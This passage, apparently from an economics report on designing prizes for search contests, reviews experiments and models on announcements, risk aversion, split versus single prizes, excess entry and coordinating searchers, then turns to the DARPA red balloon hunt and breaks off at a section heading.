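Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare, in *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, tested announcements in a contest where the first person to finish always took the whole prize. They ran 528 contests with 360 students, and in each contest two students competed for $5. To win, a student had to solve two puzzles in order, each by finding a set of items that was worth at least a target amount and fit within a weight limit. The second puzzle always had a solution, but the first had a 0%, 20% or 40% chance of having none. Students could quit while the contest was still running and earn $1 by solving a puzzle alone.

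Some pairs learned immediately when one of them had solved the first puzzle, some learned at a time fixed in advance, and others learned nothing until somebody won. In contests where the first puzzle certainly had a solution, immediate announcements made people 17 percentage points more likely to quit, and nearly all of those who quit were behind.

The results below come from contests in which the first puzzle had a 40% chance of being impossible but turned out to be solvable. Compared with telling people nothing, immediate announcements made it about 12 percentage points more likely that somebody would solve the first puzzle, though the effect was only marginally significant. People apparently kept going while they could see that their rival had not quit. They tended to leave once the rival had moved ahead, so it was 28 percentage points less likely that both would reach the second puzzle.

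An announcement at a fixed time did better. Compared with no information, it made people 18 points less likely to quit and raised the chance that someone would solve the first puzzle by 15 points. It did not significantly change the chance that both people would reach the second puzzle. When the chance of an impossible puzzle was 20%, the announcement rule made little difference.

Announcements worked best at the times by which the faster person had solved the puzzle in 50% or 60% of the contests without announcements. Announcing later lost the benefit. This comparison used only 35 contests, divided among four times, so it is a rough guide. A sponsor would also need experience with similar tasks to estimate when 50% or 60% of contests would be solved.

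These results conflict with part of the theory behind the experiment. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) predicts that a rival's progress will encourage people who are behind, because it proves that the first stage is possible. The prediction assumes a large prize and a second stage long enough for them to catch up. In the laboratory, the second stage was short, and anyone still competing when the rival won lost the chance to earn the $1. Mostagir and colleagues also suggest that people took a rival's progress as a sign that the rival was more skilled. Their experiment did not include a split pot, so it cannot show whether sharing the prize would have kept those people competing.

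The searchers' interests were different. In contests that somebody won, the losers earned about 68 cents a minute with immediate announcements and 27 cents without any, because the news let them leave earlier. When nobody won, immediate announcements reduced earnings by about 16%, because each person waited for the other to quit or make progress. A sponsor who wants people to return for later contests should consider this lost time.

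News of a find can have the opposite effect when there are many targets. In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025) had groups of four search a grid of hexagons, 5% of which contained treasure. Players saw one another's finds but not their failures, and the cost of searching changed from round to round. In one version, only the first finder could search the neighboring hexagons, so the other players could not use the find as a clue. Even so, those players searched significantly more often immediately after somebody else found a treasure.

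A find in the game left plenty of treasures for everyone else, so the game is closer to a bug bounty that pays separately for each flaw than to a contest with one target. Announcing a payment in such a bounty might encourage others to search, even if announcing a find would end a hunt for a single balloon. The players also did not know the odds in advance, so a find may have made treasure seem more common.

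In a later laboratory test based on the model from *Contests for Experimentation*, people appeared to pay more attention to their own failures than to their rivals'. Hudja's *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation* compared two-person and four-person contests that should have been equally likely to succeed. Before each period, participants learned how many attempts their group had made. The groups of four made more attempts and produced more successes than the pairs. If people discount their rivals' failures, hiding those failures will help less than the theory predicts, and inviting more people to a public contest may help more.

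A public leaderboard raises a similar problem in contests for the best entry. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, show that displaying the standings in such a contest can reduce both the amount of searching and the value of the winning result when the closing date is fixed. Their laboratory results largely agreed. A leaderboard can discourage people by showing how good a result they have to beat, whereas in a search for one target, people can be discouraged by learning that nobody has found it.

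## Allowing for risk aversion, with the evidence from experiments on entry

A split pot and a single prize attract equal numbers of risk-neutral people when every finder is equally likely to come first. Risk-averse people should prefer the split pot, because it gives each finder a guaranteed share instead of a chance at the whole prize.

In theory, sharing the prize should attract more people than the earlier calculations suggest. Experiments only partly support this, because many people who dislike risk elsewhere seem willing to take a poor gamble on a large prize.

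### Two risk-averse searchers

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, which gives each sum of money a number for how much a person values it. A common choice for a risk-averse person is the square root. Someone with square-root utility values a 50% chance of $1,000 the same as a certain $250, because half the square root of 1,000 is the square root of 250.

The thresholds below come from an additional calculation that puts two such people into the model of Gersbach and colleagues, which originally covers only risk-neutral searchers. The prize is set at 1, so winning all of it has a utility of 1 and winning half has a utility of about 0.71. Search costs are also measured in utility and are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1.

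With *T* again as the entry threshold, a rival finds the target with probability *qT*. The three entry conditions are:

- winner-takes-all: *T* = *q*(1 − *qT*/2)
- two reserved prizes of one half: *T* = 0.71*q*
- split pot: *T* = *q*(1 − 0.29*qT*)

The 0.29 is the utility that a finder loses by having to share. The table gives the resulting thresholds, with success probabilities in brackets.

| Detection probability | Winner-takes-all | Two reserved prizes of one half | Split pot |
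|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 (89%) | 0.71 (91%) | 0.77 (95%) |
| 0.5 | 0.44 (40%) | 0.35 (32%) | 0.47 (41%) |
| 0.1 | 0.10 (2.0%) | 0.07 (1.4%) | 0.10 (2.0%) |

If everyone who searches is certain to succeed, the two reserved prizes now attract more people than a single prize. They also cost the sponsor less, on average about 71% of the advertised total instead of 89%. Each searcher is sure of half the prize, and risk-averse people will accept a lower average payment for that certainty.

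This advantage disappears when the search has a substantial chance of failing. If the detection probability *q* is one half, there is often only one finder, who would much rather have the whole prize than half of it. By the formulas above, two equal reserved prizes beat a single prize only if *q* is more than about 91%, and few searches are that easy.

The split pot has a higher threshold than the single prize at every detection probability *q*, but the gap shrinks quickly as detection becomes less likely. The threshold is 16% higher when detection is certain, 5% higher when *q* is one half and 0.2% higher when *q* is one in ten. The gap shrinks because the two rules pay differently only if both people find the target, which hardly ever happens in a hard search.

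A sponsor could also reserve a smaller second prize. At a detection probability of one half, the best pair of ranked prizes gives about 98.5% of the money to the first finder and 1.5% to the second. This pair raises the threshold from 0.444 to 0.448, still below the split pot's 0.466.

No set of ranked prizes can attract more risk-averse people than a split pot of the same total, provided each finder is equally likely to take any place. If *k* people find the target under ranked prizes, each has an equal chance of each of the first *k* prizes. Those prizes add up to at most *V*, so a finder's average payment is at most *V*/*k*. The split pot pays each finder *V*/*k* for certain, and for any *k*, a risk-averse person prefers that to a gamble with the same or a lower average.

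The table measures costs in units of the utility of winning the whole prize, so its winner-takes-all thresholds are the same as those for risk-neutral people. The table therefore compares prize rules for the same two people, but doesn't show whether risk-averse people search less than others.

It also assumes a strong dislike of risk, because it applies the square root to the prize alone, as though the searcher had no other money. If people instead counted the prize together with $10,000 of savings, half of a $1,000 prize would be worth about 51% as much to them as the whole, not 71%. With certain detection, the threshold would then be 0.669 for the split pot and 0.667 for the single prize, a difference too small for a sponsor to notice.

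Many people do avoid small gambles, though. Cason and colleagues classified 60% of the women and 52% of the men in their 2010 experiment as risk-averse. These students typically chose a certain $1 over a 45% chance of $3, although the gamble was worth $1.35 on average.

Measuring costs in utility suits a search that takes mainly time and effort. If people have to spend money on fuel or equipment, a failed search leaves them poorer, which makes searching less attractive to risk-averse people under every prize rule. A split pot protects them only against losing to another finder. In a hard search, the main risk is finding nothing, and to protect searchers against that loss, a sponsor would have to pay some of their expenses.

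### Choosing between a contest and a piece rate

Cason and colleagues measured entry directly. After two sessions in which 24 students had to compete, another 69 students at Purdue University each chose six times between a contest and the piece rate. The contest was winner-takes-all in three of the choices and proportional in the other three, with the same total prize.

Each student competed against the recorded scores of three people from the earlier sessions, so nobody had to worry about taking money from someone in the room. Before choosing, students saw how many sums they and their opponents had solved at the piece rate.

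Students entered the winner-takes-all contest 85 times out of 207 (41%) and the proportional contest 129 times out of 207 (62%), though the size of the gap depended on their opponents.

| Opponents | Entered winner-takes-all | Entered proportional contest |
|---|---|---|
| A group with one exceptionally strong member | 7% | 51% |
| A stronger group | 25% | 43% |
| A weaker group | 91% | 93% |

The prize rule mattered to students who expected to lose but made almost no difference to those who expected to win. It also mattered to the slow searcher in the earlier example of two people with known abilities. That searcher was risk-neutral, so risk aversion isn't needed to explain the pattern.

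Risk-averse students entered winner-takes-all contests less often than other students, but the difference was not statistically significant. They entered proportional contests just as often as the others. The experiment is therefore better evidence that sharing a prize attracts weaker contestants than that it attracts risk-averse ones.

Some of the additional entries were probably mistakes. Cason and colleagues used everyone's earlier scores to estimate what each student could expect to earn by entering. Their figures imply that 48 of the 129 proportional entries, and about 29 of the 85 winner-takes-all entries, came from students who would have earned more on average from the piece rate. Mistakes account for about 19 of the 44 extra entries in the proportional contest. People who enter regularly might learn to avoid such mistakes.

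The proportional contests produced 40% more correct answers than the winner-takes-all contests, 1,509 against 1,077, because more people took part. Individual performance did not depend on the rule. Students who stayed out kept adding numbers for the piece rate, and including this work made the totals nearly equal, at 2,580 and 2,517. The proportional prize drew people away from the piece rate without getting more work out of them. A search sponsor might be satisfied with that, since it wants people to spend their time on its target.

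Earnings varied nearly five times as much in the winner-takes-all periods as in the proportional ones. Splitting the pot for a hard target would even out earnings much less than proportional pay did for these students.

Vandegrift, Yavas and Brown (2007), in *Incentive effects and overcrowding in tournaments*, compared a single prize with ranked prizes for the top three, keeping the total the same. Participants chose between entering the contest and being paid a piece rate. More of them entered when there were prizes for second and third place, but performance was higher under winner-takes-all.

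The two experiments gave different results on who enters. In Cason and colleagues' experiment, the winner-takes-all contest attracted stronger performers, who solved about one more sum each than the entrants to the proportional contest. Vandegrift and colleagues found that entrants' ability, relative to that of people who stayed out, was higher with ranked prizes. Both studies measured entry and performance in contests that rewarded the best scores, so neither shows what people would do if they might find nothing.

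### Trials with one prize or ten

For *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (2021), Graff Zivin and Lyons partnered with the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher Scientific to run a trial inside a real software contest in Baja California, Mexico. Employees of technology firms and local students had 54 hours to develop software that would help small clinics and laboratories get access to medical equipment. Of the 184 people who enrolled, 93 entered alone and the rest in 39 teams.

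The researchers assigned each team or individual at random to one of two contests with $15,000 in prizes. In one, the best submission won all of it. In the other, the top ten won between $600 and $6,000 each. Participants competed only against others with the same prize rule.

A third of those competing for the single prize submitted something, compared with 30% of those competing for ten prizes. The difference was far from statistically significant, and the sample was small. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the results are consistent with anything from a 13-percentage-point advantage for ten prizes to a 19-point advantage for one.

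Only 42 of the 132 teams and individuals submitted anything, so those who did submit in the ten-prize contest had roughly an even chance of winning something. They couldn't have known this beforehand, but it makes the lack of a clear increase more striking. In a survey before the winners were announced, most people in both groups, including the eventual winner of the $15,000, said they would prefer several prizes. People's stated preferences about prize rules may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will do the work.

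Judges ranked the single-prize submissions almost 25% higher for novelty, a statistically significant difference. The difference in overall quality was smaller and not significant. Teams were about 50% more likely to submit when there was a single prize, while individuals were slightly less likely to. There were only 39 teams, so this is weak evidence that teams respond differently from individuals.

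The trial measures whether people submitted and how good their submissions were, in a contest for the best entry. It does not measure the decision to enrol, because Graff Zivin and Lyons assigned the prize rules after enrolment had closed. They had told people at sign-up that the prize rule would come later, so anyone whom a single prize would have deterred had already joined.

Bol, Laviers and Sandvik (2023), in *Creativity Contests*, came closer to measuring entry. They invited 941 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to suggest ways to check that survey respondents are paying attention. Half the workers could compete for one prize of $100, and the other half for ten prizes of $10. The workers knew their prize rule before deciding whether to take part.

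About 26% of those offered ten prizes submitted at least one idea, compared with 22% of those offered one prize. Bol and colleagues conclude that the additional prizes did not increase overall participation. The extra prizes did, however, bring in more ideas from groups that the researchers say people seldom think of as innovators. In *The Trouble With Your Innovation Contests* (MIT Sloan Management Review), the researchers identify these groups as women and older people, and suggest that they are less confident of winning when there is only one prize.

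With ten prizes, the ideas were less creative on average, and people spent less time on them. That would matter less in a hunt for a balloon, where a find is equally good however long it took, but might matter in a search for a subtle software flaw. In this experiment too, people competed to have the best idea, and anyone willing to spend a few minutes could submit an idea.

Another planned trial, listed in the AEA RCT Registry of economics experiments, would have measured entry into a contest for teachers and staff at 92 offices of a music-education company. Some would compete for one $250 prize and others for ten $25 prizes. Everyone who completed the survey would also receive $5, equal to the average prize money per person in a contest with 50 entrants. This payment could hide the effect of the prize rule by giving almost everyone a reason to take part.

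In a more recent trial, reported in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2025) studied online contests with a public leaderboard and repeated attempts. They propose prizes that depend on how the contest has gone so far, as well as on the final ranking. These prizes are meant to motivate people throughout a contest, so the trial provides little evidence about whether they would have joined.

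No field trial appears to have compared prize rules in a search for a hidden target. Deck and Kimbrough's poker-chip experiment had a hidden target, but it took place in a laboratory with two people in each contest. A sponsor could run a useful trial by hiding similar objects in several towns, offering the same total prize under a different rule in each, and announcing the rule before anyone signs up. The sponsor would need to count searchers as well as finds, because a lucky find in one town could make a poor rule look good.

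### Why people enter more often than theory predicts

All the forecasts so far assume that people judge their chances correctly and want only the money. In laboratory contests with a single prize, more people usually enter than those assumptions imply.

In *Understanding Over Participation in Simple Contests*, Levy and Sarne (2018) tested this with 4,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one version of their contest, three or five people each received 4 cents and could either keep it or, with one click, give it up for a chance at a larger prize. The computer gave each entrant a random score, and the highest score won.

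The formula for predicted entry is Gersbach and colleagues' entry condition when detection is certain and everyone has the same cost. The last column below is an added calculation of what an entrant would win on average at the observed rate of entry.

| Contest | Predicted entry | Observed entry | Entry into a lottery with the same odds | Average winnings for giving up 4 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
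| Three people, 7-cent prize | 51% | 76% | 79% | 3.0 cents |
| Three people, 5-cent prize | 20% | 52% | 55% | 2.9 cents |
| Five people, 10-cent prize | 48% | 74% | 62% | 2.7 cents |
| Five people, 6-cent prize | 20% | 58% | 59% | 2.0 cents |

So many people entered that on average they would have done better to keep the 4 cents. To find out whether the entrants enjoyed competing, Levy and Sarne offered other workers a plain lottery with the same cost, prize and chance of winning. About as many bought into the lottery as had entered the contest. Levy and Sarne conclude that the excess entry has little to do with competition and probably reflects a taste for risk.

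Some of the excess entry may be error. In another version, people moved in turn and could see the best score so far. About half of those who should have stayed out entered anyway, but between 18% and 48% of those who moved first stayed out, when in theory all of them should have entered. The stakes were also tiny, and people who risk 4 cents on a click may be more careful about giving up a weekend. The experiment also used only single prizes.

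Fischbacher and Thöni (2007), in *Excess entry in an experimental winner-take-all market*, found excess entry in larger groups. One entrant, drawn at random, won a prize that grew with the number of entrants, and staying out paid 45 points on average. Theory predicted between 3 and 3.8 entrants whatever the size of the group. On average, 4.11 people entered in groups of 7, and 5.32 in groups of 11. With five entrants, each could expect only 38 points.

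These participants' guesses about how many others would enter were right on average, so they hadn't misjudged the competition. Their attitudes to risk didn't explain their choices either. But Fischbacher and Thöni paid them in points that raised their chance of winning a fixed sum of money, a method meant to make risk-averse people act as if they were risk-neutral. The experiment was therefore not designed to show how risk aversion affects entry.

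*Explaining Excess Entry in Winner-Take-All Markets* provides a more direct test by comparing a winner-takes-all game with an ordinary market entry game that has the same average payoff. Fischbacher and Thöni describe an ordinary market entry game as one in which every entrant receives the same amount, so the comparison is close to one between a single prize and a split pot when everybody is certain to find the target. Substantially more people entered the winner-takes-all game, although more should have entered the other game if they were risk-averse in the usual way.

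The experimenters found no evidence that people enjoyed winning or thought they could influence the draw. Their explanation is that people give too much weight to a small chance of a large prize. Suppose ten people find a target and the prize is $1,000. Splitting it gives each person $100, while a single prize gives each a one-in-ten chance of $1,000. Someone who treats that chance as one in five values it at $200 and prefers the single prize.

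This would give a single prize the advantage when people expect many others to succeed. If they expect only one other finder, their chance of winning the single prize if they succeed is one half. That is too large to be overrated as a small chance, and ordinary risk aversion may favor the split pot. In a very hard search, both rules offer a small chance of nearly the full prize. People who overrate small chances will be drawn to either rule, so the sponsor still has little reason to prefer one.

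Overconfidence is another possible reason for excess entry. A searcher can be overconfident about finding the target, which makes every prize rule more attractive. A searcher can also be overconfident about finding it before anyone else, which adds to the appeal only of rules that reward speed. In the earlier case of two risk-neutral people with certain detection and a $1,000 prize, suppose each expects to beat the other 70% of the time. The entry threshold under winner-takes-all rises from $667 to $769, while the split pot's threshold stays at $667 because being first earns nothing extra.

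Confidence in winning can cancel the effect of risk aversion. For a person with square-root utility, half the prize is worth 71% as much as the whole. Such a person would therefore rather race for the whole prize than share it if they think they have a better than 71% chance of beating the other finder.

Whether searchers are this confident probably depends on the task. *The Impact of Overconfidence and Ambiguity Attitude on Market Entry* reports that overconfidence raises entry into contests of skill but not into contests of chance. People were also more willing to accept unknown odds when the result depended on their own skill. Both findings suggest that single prizes would be better at attracting searchers to a bug bounty than to a hunt where success depends mainly on living near the right park.

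However, Cain, Moore and Haran point to laboratory findings that difficult tasks tend to make people underconfident, so a sponsor with a very hard target should not count on attracting many optimists. The evidence that overconfidence causes excess entry is also less secure than its popularity suggests. Much of it goes back to a 1999 experiment by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, in which most sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2018), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with both men and women in every session and only partly reproduced the main result.

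Hogarth and Karelaia show that excess entry follows whenever people assess themselves imperfectly, even if they are not overconfident on average. Those who overrate their chances enter and those who underrate them stay away, so a disproportionate number of entrants are overconfident.

Finally, some people may search for pleasure, and the effect depends on what they enjoy. Suppose that being the only winner is worth an extra $100 to each of the same two people. If their beliefs about their chances are accurate, the threshold rises from $667 to $710 under winner-takes-all, but only to $688 under a split pot, where a person is the only winner only if the other stays out. If they instead value the search itself at $100, the threshold rises to $733 under both rules.

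Fischbacher and Thöni concluded that at least some of their participants must have gained something besides money from entering, but the two experiments that tested for pleasure in winning found no sign of it. None of the three experiments involved a search. People could easily enjoy searching more in an outdoor hunt than in a laboratory, and that enjoyment would attract more searchers without favoring either a single prize or a split pot.

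## Getting searchers to look in different places

Attracting more searchers does not always mean that more places get searched. If everyone knows which place is most likely to hold the prize, most people start there and repeat one another's work. In simulations of their treasure hunt, Lampert and colleagues found that with more searching over a limited area, more treasures were found by several players at once. The entry models described so far leave out this problem because they treat searchers' chances as independent.

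### Two searchers and two places

In an invented example, a balloon is in place A with probability 0.6 and in place B with probability 0.4. Two risk-neutral people can each check one place, without knowing where the other is going. Anyone who checks the right place finds the balloon, and the prize is $1,000.

One person alone would check A and succeed 60% of the time. A second person helps only if they check B, which makes success certain.

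Suppose that two people who both find the balloon split the prize or draw lots for it. If your rival always checked A, you would average $300 by going there too and $400 by checking B. If your rival always checked B, you would average $600 at A. With no way to agree on who goes where, each person checks A with some probability *p* that makes the two places equally rewarding:

0.6(1 − *p*/2) = 0.4(1 − (1 − *p*)/2)

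This gives *p* = 0.8. Both people then go to the same place 68% of the time, and the probability of success is 72%. Each person averages $360.

Suppose the sponsor pays nothing for a joint find. The condition becomes 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.4*p*, so each person checks A with probability 0.6. The chance of success rises to 76%, the highest possible when two people follow the same rule and cannot coordinate. But each person's average reward falls from $360 to $240, so someone whose search costs $300 would no longer take part.

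This loss of searchers can outweigh the better coverage. Suppose search costs are private and equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to $500. Under the split pot, the entry threshold is $387 and the contest succeeds 60% of the time. If joint finds pay nothing, the threshold drops to $324 and the success rate drops to 56%.

A sponsor who can raise the prize can avoid this by offering about $1,316, payable only to a lone finder. This restores the $387 threshold, and the search succeeds 64% of the time. The prize costs the sponsor $599 on average, the same as the $1,000 split pot, because the sponsor keeps the money after a joint find.

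### Why paying only a lone finder improves coverage

The result holds for any number of searchers and places. Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, consider *k* identical people who each choose one place at the same time. Let *f*(*x*) be the chance that the target is in place *x*, and *p*(*x*) the chance that any one person goes there. The success probability is the sum over all places of

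*f*(*x*) × [1 − (1 − *p*(*x*))^*k*]

One more visit to *x* helps only if the target is there and nobody else looks there, which has probability *f*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*))^(*k*−1). This is also a searcher's chance of being paid at *x* when the sponsor pays only lone finders. Searchers therefore move to places with a higher expected prize until it is equal everywhere they search, and then no further move can raise the success probability. Splitting the prize among all finders also rewards people for finds that others would have made anyway, so it draws too many searchers to the most likely places.

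Collet and Korman prove that paying only a lone finder gives the best coverage possible when everyone follows the same strategy. Every other rule that depends only on the number of joint finders does worse for at least some sets of places. Fining joint finders spreads searchers too evenly. In the two-place example, a $200 fine for each joint finder would lower the chance of checking A to 57%, and the chance of success would be slightly below 76%.

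The proof assumes that people search once, that they cannot coordinate, and that no place is harder or more expensive to search than another. It also fixes the number of searchers, so it leaves out people who stay away because the rule pays them less.

*The Shared Discovery Paradox* proves that *N* searchers who are assigned places are at most 2 − 1/*N* times as likely to find the target as *N* searchers who choose their own places and split the prize. The worst case occurs when one place attracts everyone. Suppose eight people choose among nine places, one with a 50% chance of holding the target and eight with a 6.25% chance each. If all eight go to the likeliest place, each wins 6.25% of the prize on average, the same as they would by searching any other place alone. Nobody has a reason to move, so the group succeeds 50% of the time. Assigning one person to the likeliest place and the other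 seven to different places would raise that to about 94%.

Refusing to pay for joint finds is awkward in practice. Two finders can agree that only one of them will report and then share the money. The contest also has to stay open after the first report, as it does with a split pot. And a sponsor who refused to pay two people who both found a missing hiker might struggle to recruit anyone for the next search.

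### When everyone has the same clue

Khovanskaya and Sonin (2007), in *Coordination, Duplication of Efforts, and the Role of Public Information in R&D*, show that a sponsor can reduce the chance of a find by publishing its best guess about where the target is. In their model, searchers who share the prize cover separate areas when they have no information about the target's location. A public hint makes those areas overlap around the most likely spot and leaves other areas unsearched.

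*The Shared Discovery Paradox* quantifies a similar problem. Eight people look for a target hidden in one of sixteen boxes, and each gets an independent clue that names the right box 20% of the time.

| What the eight people do | Success probability |
|---|---|
| All open the box that the combined clues favor | 38% |
| Open eight different boxes, ignoring the clues | 50% |
| Combine the clues and choose for themselves, splitting the prize | 60% |
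| Each follow their own clue | 83% |
| Open the eight likeliest boxes, one each | 86% |

Combining the clues makes the best guess nearly twice as accurate as a single clue, but people who then choose for themselves open fewer than three different boxes on average. Private clues spread people out without the sponsor's help, but that advantage depends on the clues being independent. If each person is more than about 79% likely to repeat a common source, combining the clues and splitting the prize does better than having each person follow their own clue.

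Alpern and Broom (2026), in *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)*, study searchers who share an imperfect pointer and divide the treasure among those who reach it first. They find that competition makes each searcher follow the pointer less often as the group grows. If the pointer is right 70% of the time, each searcher in a very large group follows it about 70% of the time.

### Duplication in a longer search

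When a search lasts for days or weeks, people can also waste time on places that a rival has already found empty. *A Simple Model of Equilibrium in Search Procedures* (Fershtman and Rubinstein, 1997) describes two players who open boxes in search of one prize. The first to find the prize keeps all of it, and neither player sees which boxes the other has opened.

The players would finish soonest by dividing the boxes between them, but that arrangement is unstable if the search takes more than two rounds. If there are ten boxes and each player opens one a day, a player who knows the other's order can open each box the day before the other reaches it, and so win 90% of the time. Both players therefore search in random order, and they often open boxes the other has already searched. If one box is only slightly more likely than the others to hold the prize, there is some chance that neither player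 starts with it.

The random search takes 3.85 days on average, according to an additional calculation. The search would take an average of three days if the players divided the boxes, and 5.5 days if one person searched alone.

In *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure*, Chatterjee and Evans (2004) let the rivals see each other's past choices. In each period, two firms each choose one of two research projects to work on. If the projects differ only in their chance of being the right one, the firms duplicate each other's work only as much as is efficient. If the projects also differ in other ways, such as cost, there can be too much duplication or too little. In *Duplicative search*, Matros and Smirnov (2016) report that when costs differ, there is an equilibrium in which the firms work on the costlier project too often.

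Searchers can duplicate each other's work too little, because a second look at one place is sometimes worth more than a first look at another. Suppose the target has a 90% chance of being in place A and a 10% chance of being in place B, and each look at the right place independently misses it half the time. After one look at A, a second look there adds 22.5 percentage points to the probability of success, while a first look at B adds only five.

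In Matros and Smirnov's model, two players look for treasure on an island. Everyone can see which parts the players have already searched, and in each period each player chooses how much of the rest to search. If both find the treasure at the same moment, neither gets anything. If the players cannot coordinate within a period, they search so much that their expected profit is zero.

For example, say the treasure is worth $1,000 and searching the whole island costs $500. Two players each search a random half of the island for $250, and together they cover three-quarters of it on average. Each has a 25% chance of being the only finder, which is worth $250, the same as the cost of the search. If they could agree to search different halves, they would spend the same money, cover the whole island and make an average profit of $250 each.

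Related models suggest that rivals can also search too little. *Shipwrecks and treasure hunters* (2018) finds that two rivals usually search too much, but may search too little if they are moderately patient. *Treasure game*, which models more players, finds that they search too much on small islands and free ride on each other's searching on large ones. A sponsor with a large area to cover therefore has to worry about searchers holding back as well as overlapping.

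### Assigning areas

The next table uses the two-place example again and assumes that both people search. It leaves out publishing where people have already looked, because each person looks only once.

| Arrangement with a $1,000 prize | Success probability | Each person's average reward | Sponsor's average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split pot | 72% | $360 | $720 |
| Nothing for a joint find | 76% | $240 | $480 |
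| Split pot, plus $200 for each verified empty place | 75% | $442 | $884 |
| One place assigned to each person | 100% | $500 | $1,000 |

Assigning areas gives the highest chance of success and the strongest incentive to enter, since nobody has to share. The $500 is the average of the $600 expected by the person sent to A and the $400 expected by the person sent to B. Someone sent to B might then decide not to search. The sponsor could prevent this by paying $833 for a find in A and $1,250 for a find in B, which makes each assignment worth $500.

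The sponsor may not need to enforce the assignments. Bavly, Heller and Schreiber (2020) show in *Social Welfare in Search Games with Asymmetric Information* that recommendations are enough if people would rather search a worse place alone than share a better one, and if they rank the places as the sponsor does. In the example, searching B alone is worth $400 and sharing A is worth $300, so the person sent to B has no reason to switch to A.

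If A had a 70% chance of containing the balloon, sharing A would be worth $350 to each person and searching B alone only $300, so both would search A. Raising the prize for a find in B from $1,000 to just over $1,167 would lead one of them to search B instead, and would cost the sponsor about $50 more on average.

A bonus at one location may lead people to search a different one that they had neglected. Bavly and colleagues give an example with two players and four locations in which adding 5% to the reward at one location raises success from 85% to 100%. The bonus draws one player away from a location that both had been searching. That player now competes with the other at the location with the bonus, so the other moves to the one nobody had searched.

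In a longer search, people may be tempted to search each other's zones, as Fershtman and Rubinstein's players would. However, Matros, Ponomareva and colleagues (2019), in *Search without observability*, find that zones assigned in advance can be self-enforcing and can do as well as letting everyone see where others search. The published version, *Search without looking* (2022), also concludes that non-binding zones can reduce duplication. Fershtman and Rubinstein's model allows a stable division if each player can finish their half in one round. A sponsor could therefore keep the zones small enough to search quickly, or pay people only for finds in their own zone.

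Assigning areas also fails if the person responsible for the right area doesn't turn up. For searchers who cannot coordinate, *Multi-Round Cooperative Search Games with Multiple Players* (2018) suggests having everyone follow the best random plan for a smaller group. The search then does at least as well as that smaller group would, whoever drops out. An open call may have no list of participants, but the sponsor could let people claim areas on a public map, which would also let them choose areas that are easy for them to reach.

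### Publishing where people have already looked

A public map of searched areas is easier to run than dividing the areas among searchers, and it keeps people from searching places already found empty. In the ten-box example, suppose the players learn each evening which boxes are empty but still choose at random among the rest. The average search then takes 3.25 days instead of 3.85, which achieves most of the time savings from dividing the boxes. If searching costs each player $50 a day and the prize is $1,000, each player's average profit rises from about $308 to $338, so the map gives people slightly more reason to enter.

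Matros and colleagues similarly find that welfare is never lower when rivals can see one another's searches. In the island model, however, players know everything about past searches and still make no profit, because they search the same places in the same period and respond to the competition by searching too much. A map of where people plan to search next would help more, provided they stick to their plans.

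The entries also have to be accurate. A searcher can gain by marking a promising area as empty to keep rivals out of it. Honest entries can mislead too if searches sometimes miss the target. In the two-place example, if a search of A has an even chance of missing the balloon, one failed search only lowers the chance that the balloon is there from 60% to 43%. A sponsor could show how many people have searched each area and how thoroughly. Showing failed searches may discourage people who doubt that anyone can find the target, as can announcing that no one has found it yet.

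### Paying for verified empty areas

A sponsor could also pay people for showing that a place is empty. In the table, the sponsor offers $200 for each empty place, and two people split the fee if both check it. This lowers the chance that each person goes to A from 80% to 70%, because B is more often empty and so checking it earns the fee more often. The success probability rises to 75%, close to the best that uncoordinated searchers can do, and the average reward also rises.

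The improvement does not have to cost the sponsor more. With a prize of about $814 and a fee of $163, each person averages $360 and the sponsor pays $720, as with the original split pot, but the search still succeeds 75% of the time. Part of each person's pay now comes from failed searches, which should appeal to risk-averse people.

In a large search, nearly every area is empty, so fees for searching empty areas could use up most of the budget. They would also attract people to places that are easy to check and unlikely to contain anything. The sponsor would have to limit the fee to a list of areas worth searching and pay only once for each, which would make the contest more like hiring people to search. The sponsor would also need evidence that people had searched properly. A GPS track would not be enough, because it can show that somebody walked through a park but not how carefully they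 looked.

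## Rewarding teams and recruiters: the DARPA balloon hunt and its successors

DARPA spread the ten balloons in its hunt across a continent and nobody assigned search areas, so anyone who wanted the prize had to recruit enough people to cover it all. The hunt therefore had two levels of prize rules. DARPA's rule decided which team got the money, and each team's leaders chose how to reward the people who helped them.

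### The rules and the result

DARPA announced the hunt, officially the DARPA Network Challenge, on October 29, 2009, five weeks before the balloons went up. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* (Tang, Cebrian and colleagues, 2011) describes how it worked. The balloons appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern on a Saturday, at public sites visible from nearby roads, and were due to come down at 5 p.m. local time. DARPA was ready to put them up again the next day and to accept answers for up to a week. An agent at each balloon gave out certificates. Teams entered locations on a website and learned which ones were right.

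Between teams, the contest was winner-takes-all, and the MIT team took the whole $40,000. A team from the Georgia Tech Research Institute came second with nine balloons. Two teams found eight, and five found seven. According to DARPA, 58 teams found at least two.

The rules also let teams trade sightings. George Hotz, a hacker known for unlocking the iPhone, located eight balloons, four of them by trading with other teams.

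Published accounts disagree about how many people took part, mostly because they count different things. DARPA registered 4,367 individuals, but several could belong to one team, and the form did not ask for a team name. DARPA concluded from interviews and the 922 submissions to its website that 50 to 100 serious teams competed. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010), the MIT team's own account, mistakenly describes the registrants as 4,000 teams. DARPA's estimate of 350,000 participants includes people who only knew about the hunt and would have reported a balloon if they had seen one. None of these figures measures how many people chose to put time, effort or money into searching.

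The size of the MIT team is also uncertain. Pickard and colleagues report almost 4,400 recruits, and DARPA reports almost 5,400. The lower number fits the team's own data better. Those data contain 845 separate recruitment trees, each started by someone who joined without a recruiter, and members recruited an average of 0.80 others. Since everyone else had exactly one recruiter, these figures imply a total of about 4,200.

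### How the MIT team shared the money

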